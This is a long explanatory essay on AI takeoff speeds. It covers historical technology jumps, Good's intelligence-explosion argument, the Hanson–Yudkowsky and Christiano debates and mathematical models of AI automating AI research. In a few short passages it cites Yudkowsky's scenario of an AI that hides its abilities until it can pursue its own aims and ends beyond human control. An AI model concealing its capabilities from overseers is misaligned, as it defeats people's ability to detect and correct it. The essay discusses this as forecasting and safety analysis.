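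Some jumps are steady progress that people notice late. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. Aircraft gained speed and range for the next sixteen years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. When an aircraft could fly the 1,600 or so miles without landing, the record jumped to reflect all the speed gained in those years. Grace thinks someone who had followed rocket progress could have predicted the missile jump of 1957 in the same way.

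### How common such jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) treats the 32% as a loose upper bound because the researchers went looking for abrupt cases, which makes jumps look more common than they are across technologies in general.

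Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to correct for this in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors weren't looking for jumps. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 19 seemed big. Sempere guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. This sample is fairer, but Sempere's judgements are rougher because they relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article.

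Progress often stays fast after a jump. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 ceramic and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance is a reason to expect more fast progress.

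### Technical jumps and social change

Of the ten large jumps, only nuclear weapons clearly changed society at once. Two bombs destroyed two cities and altered relations between the great powers within weeks. The 1866 cable quickly affected trade and news, and the intercontinental missile quickly affected military planning, but these effects were narrower. The remaining seven jumps changed little at first. The 1858 cable failed long before Lincoln was shot, so news of the shooting still reached London by ship. Airlines did not offer regular aeroplane flights across the Atlantic until 1939, twenty years after the first non-stop crossing.

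Important inventions have also arrived without a clear jump. Book production in Western Europe doubled about every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, so growth sped up but there was no single leap. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell fastest slightly before penicillin came into wide use. American cotton production grew as fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 as it did afterwards.

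A technology that improves gradually for its builders can reach other people suddenly. A commenter on Sempere's essay asked whether progress in large ships was "continuous" for Tokugawa Japan. British and American navies had adopted steam over several decades, but most people around Edo Bay first saw a steam warship when Perry's squadron arrived.

### Fields where many people are already trying

Grace left open whether jumps are rarer when more people work directly on what researchers are measuring. Some AI forecasters, including Christiano, think they are. In a crowded field, rival teams try each promising improvement soon after it becomes affordable, so easy gains do not pile up. In a neglected field, one project can collect the accumulated gains all at once. For example, few people before 1918 had any reason to fire a shell 40 kilometres into the air, so the first army that wanted to could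 beat the record by a wide margin.

New approaches also tend to start out worse than the ones they replace, as aircraft did. The more people care about the result, the sooner they notice and invest in a promising new approach, so it usually overtakes the old one after years of visible improvement.

AI Impacts' data only loosely fit this argument. Sixteen of the trends measure useful features that are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less robust ones. Six trends measure something closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and these averaged 0.3 jumps each. However, six is a small sample, and poor data make jumps in some of these trends easier to miss.

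There are also serious exceptions to the theory that jumps are less likely in fields where many people are working. People had been improving explosives for about a thousand years when physicists discovered fission. Physicists had looked for better superconductors since 1911, and after 1957 they took the leading theory to rule out superconduction at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. Then researchers tried ceramics, and the record went from about 35 degrees to 93 in a year. Heavy effort does little to prevent surprises if everyone is searching in the wrong place. It can also be hard to say which fields are crowded. In 1903 many people were working on flight if balloons and airships count, but few were working on aeroplanes. Anyone who defines the field after the fact can make the theory fit any jump.

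For AI, the argument implies that overall ability should rise in fairly small steps, because rival companies are all trying to raise it. A particular skill that nobody was trying to improve could still appear suddenly. One company could also try to get far ahead by vastly outspending the rest, but AI improves so fast that even a huge gain equals only a few years of progress at the usual rate. If a measure of ability doubles every year, for example, a ten-year jump requires a thousandfold improvement in one step. When leading AI projects cost about $100 million, another commenter on Sempere's essay considered a secret project costing $1 trillion. The computing used for AI was then growing so fast that spending 10,000 times as much would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead, too little to count as even a moderate jump.

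AI Impacts concluded that the chance of a large jump around the arrival of AGI is low by default, and found the arguments that AGI is different "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Sempere guessed 30% for a large and robust jump in AI at some point, well above the 8% from the sample, and admitted that this adjustment was not principled. The effort argument makes the lower estimates more plausible for AI as a whole. But all these estimates are based on technologies that people developed, and Sempere concedes that they might apply only "while humans are the ones doing the research".

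## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the dispute over its speed

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, considered what would happen if machines became better than people at designing machines. He gave his answer in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Set out as steps, it runs:

1. People will build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
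2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better machine than any person could.
4. That machine could design a better one in turn, and so on, with each improvement at least as easy for its designer as the one before. *(Good assumes this without arguing for it.)*
5. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

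Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument does have a gap at step 4. Steps 1 to 3 support the claim that the first machine, as a better designer than the people who built it, should be able to improve on their design. They don't show that the second machine can make an equally large improvement, because the problems may get harder faster than the machines get better at solving them.

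The missing assumption is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls this the proportionality thesis. Suppose that the first machine is 10% more intelligent than people. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, the tenth is 2.6 times as intelligent as people and the fiftieth 117 times. If the gain instead halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines never exceed human intelligence by more than about 21%.

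These percentages make sense only if intelligence is a single measurable quantity, which many psychologists doubt. Chalmers shows that the argument also works with any ability that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability. Programming is an obvious candidate. Other abilities, such as doing science, would then grow only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability.

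Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the first nuclear reactor to show how strongly growth depends on the size of each gain and on how long it takes to arrive. Enrico Fermi's team started the reactor in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same ratio, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

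For AI, the corresponding ratio is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If the ratio is below 1, progress dies out, and if it is slightly above 1, AI grows much as an economy does. Yudkowsky expects a ratio well above 1 and short delays between improvements, because an AI could rewrite its own code or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He says he uses the reactor only as an illustration, since the behavior of uranium is not evidence about minds.

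### Vinge on the limits of prediction

Good's argument is about the level of intelligence machines could reach, and Vinge added a claim about what people could know beforehand. He wrote that science-fiction writers had once set their marvels millions of years ahead, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future". A forecaster would need to be about as intelligent as a superintelligent machine to work out in detail what it would do.

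Vinge distinguished this from mere speed. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human mind that runs, say, a million times faster, which anyone can roughly imagine. But he doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. We can't foresee the actions of a mind that differs from ours as ours differs from a dog's.

We can predict more than Vinge's metaphor of a wall suggests. An amateur playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict a loss. Vinge himself made several forecasts, including that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His point limits what anyone can say about the world after an intelligence explosion, but people can still estimate whether one will start, or how quickly.

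### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a very fast takeoff is the human brain. It is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has largely the same parts, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. Natural selection achieved this without foresight, by keeping helpful random mutations. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, the process should have slowed down. The fossils show no such slowdown. By Yudkowsky's figures, *Australopithecus* took about 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took about 1.8 million to evolve into modern humans, while brain size grew at a steady or slightly rising rate.

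The gains may have become harder while natural selection came to favour intelligence strongly enough to hide the slowdown. Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearers' reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N* individuals, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to 2.2 million years, longer than the period since *Homo erectus*. If the benefit of each new mutation had shrunk that much, human intelligence would hardly have evolved further.

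Yudkowsky then considers a mind that can improve itself. Evolution did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to design modern humans. Farming, science and computers brought enormous gains, but nobody could use those gains to build a larger or better-designed human brain. An AI could use each improvement to itself to make the next one. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving AI either to get stuck or to improve very rapidly, with only a narrow range of outcomes in between.

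This is a good argument against the view that every step up in intelligence must require exponentially more effort than the last, but it is much weaker evidence about speed. It relies on one lineage and a few fossils, and Yudkowsky calls his own short version "incredibly oversimplified". The steps that are hard for engineers may also differ from those that were hard for evolution. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter far more than extra hardware, and saw no point in predicting AI from graphs of computing power. Since then, much of the progress has come from training larger models on more hardware. The language model GPT-3, for example, had more than a hundred times as many adjustable numbers as GPT-2. If progress in AI continues to need more hardware, the delays will be longer than he supposed.

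### Was culture a one-time gain?

Perhaps language set humans apart instead, by letting each generation keep what the last had learned and add to it, as in Tomasello's ratchet. If this ability to accumulate knowledge accounts for most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, a more intelligent AI would not repeat that gain, because a species can acquire the ability only once and humans already have it.

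Yudkowsky follows this objection through five rounds of reply and counter-reply. He argues that chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra, so communication cannot be the whole explanation. He also thinks people may have only just passed the threshold for accumulating knowledge. Speech is slow, and every child spends years relearning what adults already know, whereas an AI could copy a skill exactly or make thousands of copies of its best researcher. Printing arrived long after writing and still seems to have brought large gains. But he concedes that the step from no accumulation to a little may have mattered more than any later improvement could, and that it is hard to settle the question from growth records.

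His reply makes further large gains plausible, but they may not be the kind he needs. If AI's advantage lies in copying and sharing, the gains come more from many systems working together than from a single machine redesigning itself. Language models have also already learned from much of what people have written, so they cannot gain that part of the cultural inheritance a second time.

### One system or a whole economy

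In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias, mainly about whether one system could pull ahead. Astral Codex Ten summarises Hanson's view as a gradual build-up, like the progress from gears to steam engines to railways. In this view, many firms would improve AI and trade their improvements, so each project would contribute only a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky expected one project to develop an AI that could keep improving itself, and that project would then leave everyone else behind.

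In his later account of the debate, Yudkowsky asks why the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. The reason is that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, largely because China could import what others had already worked out. Early humans did keep pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not spread to another species.

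The outcome for AI therefore depends partly on whether improvements spread between projects as technologies do or stay within one lineage as genes do. Hanson expected successful designs to become more alike, which would make improvements easy to trade. Yudkowsky argued that AI designs varied so much that one project's code was useless to another, and that projects had an incentive to keep breakthroughs secret. He also thought fast enough growth would make the other factors irrelevant. A rival one week behind is a close competitor if AI doubles in ability every year, but it may have no chance if the leader goes from human level to far beyond it in that week.

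They also disagreed about method. Hanson distrusted new theories about unfamiliar things and preferred to extend patterns already measured, such as the past growth modes of the world economy. Yudkowsky replied that a pattern lasts only as long as its causes do. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months because human engineers work at a certain speed, it should double sooner when faster minds do the engineering. A mind running a million times faster than a human's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and as much as a person could do between the time of Socrates and that of Turing in about 21 hours. It would be strange if such minds still took 18 months to develop the next chip, although factories and experiments would not speed up with them.

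Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who reasons from past patterns picks a different one. Hanson chose farming and industry, Kurzweil chose computer chips, and someone online chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", none of which had come true. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's own choice of human evolution.

Later events have supported Hanson's views on the trade in ideas between AI developers more than his views on technology. Most leading language models use the same basic design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and rival companies have usually matched one another's advances within months. Yudkowsky had already admitted in 2013 that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing ideas, and said that this had moved him towards Hanson's view. But Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be software copies of scanned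 human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. Neither man's main claim has been tested, because both concern what happens once AI can do most AI research.

### Christiano's continuous takeoff

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, revived the case for gradual change without relying on scanned brains. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will make it first. Before there is an AI that can transform the world in a year, there should therefore be one that can do it in several years. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it. The feedback loop still speeds up, but it starts in a world that weaker AI has already changed. Christiano isn't certain of this, and according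 to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because chimpanzees are a slightly worse version of humans but achieve almost none of what humans do. Christiano answers that natural selection selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, and hardly at all for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department, so its sales leap when someone finally does. AI companies are trying hard to make their systems useful, so they should find such improvements early.

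In a live commentary on the 2018 essay, Yudkowsky replied that natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, so a small change in design must have been enough to give humans so many abilities at once (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that AI developers could come across a similar change. He also denied that a system with 95% of the necessary ideas will have anything like 95% of the effect, and asked where to find an earlier company with nearly all of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value.

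Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzees is better, but it assumes that developers notice the improvements within their reach. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, an online discussion, raises the possibility that developers are slow to recognise a big breakthrough. If so, unused potential would build up, much as it did in chimpanzees, until someone used it all at once.

### Four years before one

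Christiano makes the disagreement over takeoff speed testable by measuring whether world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. The four-year doubling has to be complete by then because any year in which output doubles also belongs to a four-year period in which it doubles. Without that requirement, both slow and fast takeoffs would meet the test.

AI Impacts applied the same ratio to history, looking for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only apparent cases fall between 10,000 and 3,000 BCE, so the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard. The output figures for those early millennia are partly guesswork.

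However, the test measures the economy, so AI could develop gradually and still fail it. The reason, according to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, is that AI may remain a tiny part of the economy until shortly before it dominates. Suppose AI produces a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else stays the same. Total output grows by about 1% in the first year, 9% in the second and 82% in the third, and more than fivefold in the fourth. No four-year doubling comes before the fourth year's jump, even though AI grows at a constant rate.

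Yudkowsky expects the test to fail for other reasons. Regulators can keep useful AI off the market for years. In 2021 he pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that approval took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly help. An AI with its own aims might also hide its abilities until it could safely pursue those aims. In his main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". World output would not show this in advance, so a forecaster who shares his fears needs to watch something other than economic statistics.

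### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet, because their views imply much the same events until AI becomes very powerful. In November 2021 they found one difference, over whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for the world's best secondary-school students. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by then at 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

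At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved every problem except the sixth, which was the hardest. Each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men thought a gold medal unlikely. Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result should roughly double the odds an observer gives to Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. An observer who gave Yudkowsky a 30% chance of being right should now give him about 46%. Christiano had written in early 2022 that a gold medal might raise his own probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, a similar increase.

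Even this may be too generous, because the bet was about how soon AI would reach a certain level, while the dispute is about how abruptly it gets there. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, after people translated the problems into a formal language and let the systems work on some of them for up to three days. So a slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano's argument implies, although progress was faster than he expected.

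### How fast is "slow"?

The table compares these forecasts with the growth of the past.

| Case | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Great Britain, 1830s to 1860s | About 30 years |
| World economy today | About 25 years |
| Christiano's continuous takeoff | 4 years, and later 1 year |
| Hanson's next growth mode, as he described it in 2008 | A week to a month, after a transition of a few years at most |
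| Yudkowsky's fast takeoff | Possibly no visible change until AI is already beyond human control |

Hanson argued for gradual change in the 2008 debate, but the economy he described would grow more in a year than the world economy has grown since the Stone Age. Christiano describes an intermediate stage in which the economy doubles in four years, more than seven times as fast as Britain's did in the quickest part of its industrial revolution.

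Tom Davidson's model of AI progress belongs to the "slow" school, but according to Astral Codex Ten, AI in the model goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. It goes well beyond human ability within another year. By comparison, American workers took two centuries to move out of farming.

In a continuous takeoff, governments would see the change coming and researchers could test weaker systems before stronger ones arrived, though no single group would control the outcome. In Yudkowsky's version, whoever builds the first AI able to set off an intelligence explosion would have to make it safe in advance, with no chance to learn from mistakes. Even the gradual version would leave only a few years to pass new laws, far less time than Britain took to pass its factory laws.

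## The mathematics of AI improving AI

I. J. Good assumed that when machines design better machines, each improvement is at least as easy as the last. Economists who study research use an equation that instead accounts for how much faster research goes when more people do it and how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI systems take the place of the people, the equation gives a condition for an intelligence explosion.

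### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain technological progress in a whole economy. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

- *A* is the level of technology. For AI it usually means the efficiency of the software, so when *A* doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work.
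- d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- *δ* (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers work twice as fast. Jones took it to be at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts.
- *β* (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

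Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*). If the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as *A* rises. To keep it steady, *L*^*λ* has to grow as fast as *A*^*β*. With a *λ* of 0.6 and a *β* of 0.5, for example, each doubling of *A* requires 78% more researchers, so doubling the number of researchers keeps the growth rate steady through 1.2 doublings of *A*. The ratio *λ*/*β*, 1.2 in this example, is the returns to research effort, or *r*.

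Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the amount of compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ*(*CA*)^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*) = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

and the percentage growth rate becomes *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*). With a fixed amount of compute, this rate rises with *A* if *λ* is greater than *β*, which is the same as saying that *r* is above 1. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if *λ* is smaller, progress slows down. This is the 1960 population equation with software in place of people and *λ* − *β* in place of *k*.

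The letter *r* can cause confusion, because Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β* rather than the ratio *λ*/*β*. The two are always on the same side of 1, but their values can differ. If *λ* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.25, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.05. Progress speeds up if the ratio is above 1, and how sharply it speeds up depends on the difference *λ* − *β*, since each doubling of *A* takes 2^−(*λ*−*β*) times as long as the one before.

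### Estimates of r

When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for three fields of AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and used existing estimates of how fast each field's software had improved. Their central estimates ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% range was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The ranges for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error (0.38 to 2.71), extended below it.

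Counting papers misses ideas that cross from one field to another, such as residual connections, a technique in language models that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked at OpenAI alone, from late 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. If compute makes up two-thirds of research effort and staff the rest, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, which gives an *r* of about 0.96. But OpenAI also drew on academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so this figure may be too low.

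A researcher's choice of how to measure effort can therefore decide whether the answer is above or below 1, even before allowing for a shortage of compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill conclude that statistics on past progress have little more to offer and that experiments would settle more. They suggest, for example, giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and counting the improvements they find.

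### A tenfold pace within a year and a half

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what these estimates would mean if they held after full automation. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results across the three fields gave them a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. The calculation then runs as follows:

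1. The difference *λ* − *β* is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.
2. For the pace to rise tenfold, *A* has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times.
3. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. The first doubling therefore takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4, the third 2.6, and so on.
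4. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

After about a year and a half, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

This calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that *r* stays constant, and that no shortage of compute or data slows progress. It also assumes that doubling efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. It is cautious in assuming that the first doubling takes as long as it does now, since automation would add a vast new workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could process about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work, so those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and it applies only if expert-level AI costs no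 more to run than today's systems.

The weakest input is *λ*. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones expected researchers to get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and say that the data cannot determine *λ* and *β* separately, though their ratio may be more reliable. The table varies *λ* and adjusts *β* to keep the ratio at 1.39, with the first doubling fixed at 4.5 months.

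| *λ* | *β* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings needed for a tenfold pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 89% | 20 | 37 months |

With a *λ* of 0.6, progress reaches the tenfold pace after three years instead of a year and a half. Twenty doublings also mean a millionfold gain in efficiency, compared with a few hundredfold in the first row, so *r* would have to stay above 1 through much more progress.

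Chan and colleagues list further reasons for doubt. The estimates of *r* come from years when compute was growing fast, and some software improvements pay off mainly at large scale. The transformer, for instance, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If compute stopped growing, *r* might be lower than the historical data suggest. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including these could raise *r*.

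### Forethought's simulation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a simulation that includes a jump in pace when AI takes over the research and a ceiling on how good software can become, both of which this calculation lacks. In the simulation, an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The amount of compute then stays fixed. The simulation advances one software doubling at a time. After each doubling, it calculates how long the next will take and lowers *r* slightly, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling.

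| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible gain in efficiency before the ceiling | 10⁶ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁶ |
| Doublings in pace from doubling the number of AI researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because research also needs compute and researchers working in parallel duplicate effort. In a simple version of the model, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 30^0.3, or about 2.8, for a total of about 15. Forethought chose a central value of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

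The central value of *r* involves more guesswork. Forethought started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it to 2.8, because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run. An allowance for improvements after initial training raised it to 4. Forethought then cut it to 3 and then 1.7, because compute would no longer be growing, and finally to 1.2, because researchers would have used up more of the easy gains by 2030. Without the doubling, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

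Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, AI made at least three years' worth of progress in one year, and in about 20% it made at least ten years' worth. In four months, it made at least three years' worth in about 40% of runs and at least ten years' worth in about 10%. Three years is roughly the time between the language model GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Since Forethought attributes only half of recent progress to software, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress in the simulation.

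In the central case, almost all the extra speed comes from the initial jump in labour, which makes AI research about eight times as fast. The feedback loop mostly keeps research from slowing down again. As software approaches the ceiling, *r* falls evenly from 1.2 to zero. It drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and until then each doubling is at most 3 or 4% quicker than the last. The runaway acceleration that Good described requires *r* to start well above the central estimate and the ceiling to be far away.

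### Loops that include chips and factories

Even if the software loop is too weak to speed up, AI could design better chips or, with robots, build more chip factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives rough odds that each loop would speed up once AI had taken it over, assuming no interference from regulation or conflict.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of speeding up alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Possible gain |
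|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | – | 10¹² |
| Better chip designs | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 75% | 10⁶ |
| More chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% | 10⁵ with energy collected on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to produce accelerating growth because their returns look higher. Each doubling of research on computing hardware has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, although this measure of research includes spending on equipment as well as labour. In factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives returns of 1, and any improvement in their design pushes the returns higher. So progress could surge after AI takes over software research, stall when the software gains run out, and speed up again years later as new factories open.

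### Very fast growth without a singularity

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, all the later doublings together add less than two months to the 17 months, so the formula reaches infinity after about 19 months. They say that real constraints make this impossible. Ord shows that even the mathematics need not lead to infinity, because a quantity can grow faster than every exponential and still be finite at every date. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself once a year grows to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the first four years. After ten years it has 309 digits, but it never becomes infinite.

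If the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* × log *A*, growth is faster than exponential but has no singularity. Ord thinks this could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers, for example because they learned a little from one another. Jones's equation excludes this possibility because it uses a fixed power of *A*, so growth becomes hyperbolic as soon as 1 + *λ* − *β* exceeds 1.

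His stronger argument is that each generation of AI takes time to produce. Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a better AI system started work on its successor at every instant. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and test each new version, so ability rises in steps. If every step takes at least a week, only finitely many steps can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement by that date is finite, however large the steps are.

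For AI to reach infinite ability by a finite date, its ability must eventually pass every limit, and the generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord calls the second requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time. The condition is met if each generation takes half as long as the one before. Generation times can also shrink towards zero without meeting it. If they are 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first hundred generations take 5.2 years and the first million take 14.4, and the total has no upper limit.

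The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had worked on a case of the second kind decades earlier, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve in two once artificial computer scientists had doubled the size of the profession. His equations reach infinity in under five years if annual spending initially buys as much research capacity as the whole human profession has. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that spending, and about 21 with a hundredth. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought the scientific community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within 11 years. He compared the result to receiving a century's inventions in a single year.

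In Ord's simpler version, the first doubling of computing speed takes 2 years, the second 1 year, the third 6 months, and so on, for a total of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years. The last column of the table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than 3 months.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Year reached with no minimum | Year reached with a 0.25-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
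| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 9 | 512 | 3.992 | 5 |

The two series are identical until year 3.75. At year 4, the first is infinite and the second has completed five doublings, a factor of 32. The second then grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year.

Ord expects some minimum like this because training runs and experiments take time. He therefore thinks an explosion may go through several phases. Growth starts at the pace of human research and speeds up as AI shortens each generation. When the generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as AI approaches some limit on its ability. Progress would still be fast even if AI only made research ten times as fast, since each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress.

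An observer in the middle of such a process could not tell whether it was heading for a singularity. If some measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but there would be no singularity if that pattern continued. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, since these show how much further the process could speed up.

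Some measures can also reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If an AI system's reliability on a set of tasks rises to 100%, the average time between its mistakes on those tasks becomes infinite, even though it may be no better at anything else.

### Why many weak researchers do not add up to a strong one

Ord points out that when *A* stands for efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which is not the same as an explosion in intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Jones's equation, research labour is a single total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, and that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a much stronger one. This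 is hard to believe, because some research problems are beyond every one of the students.

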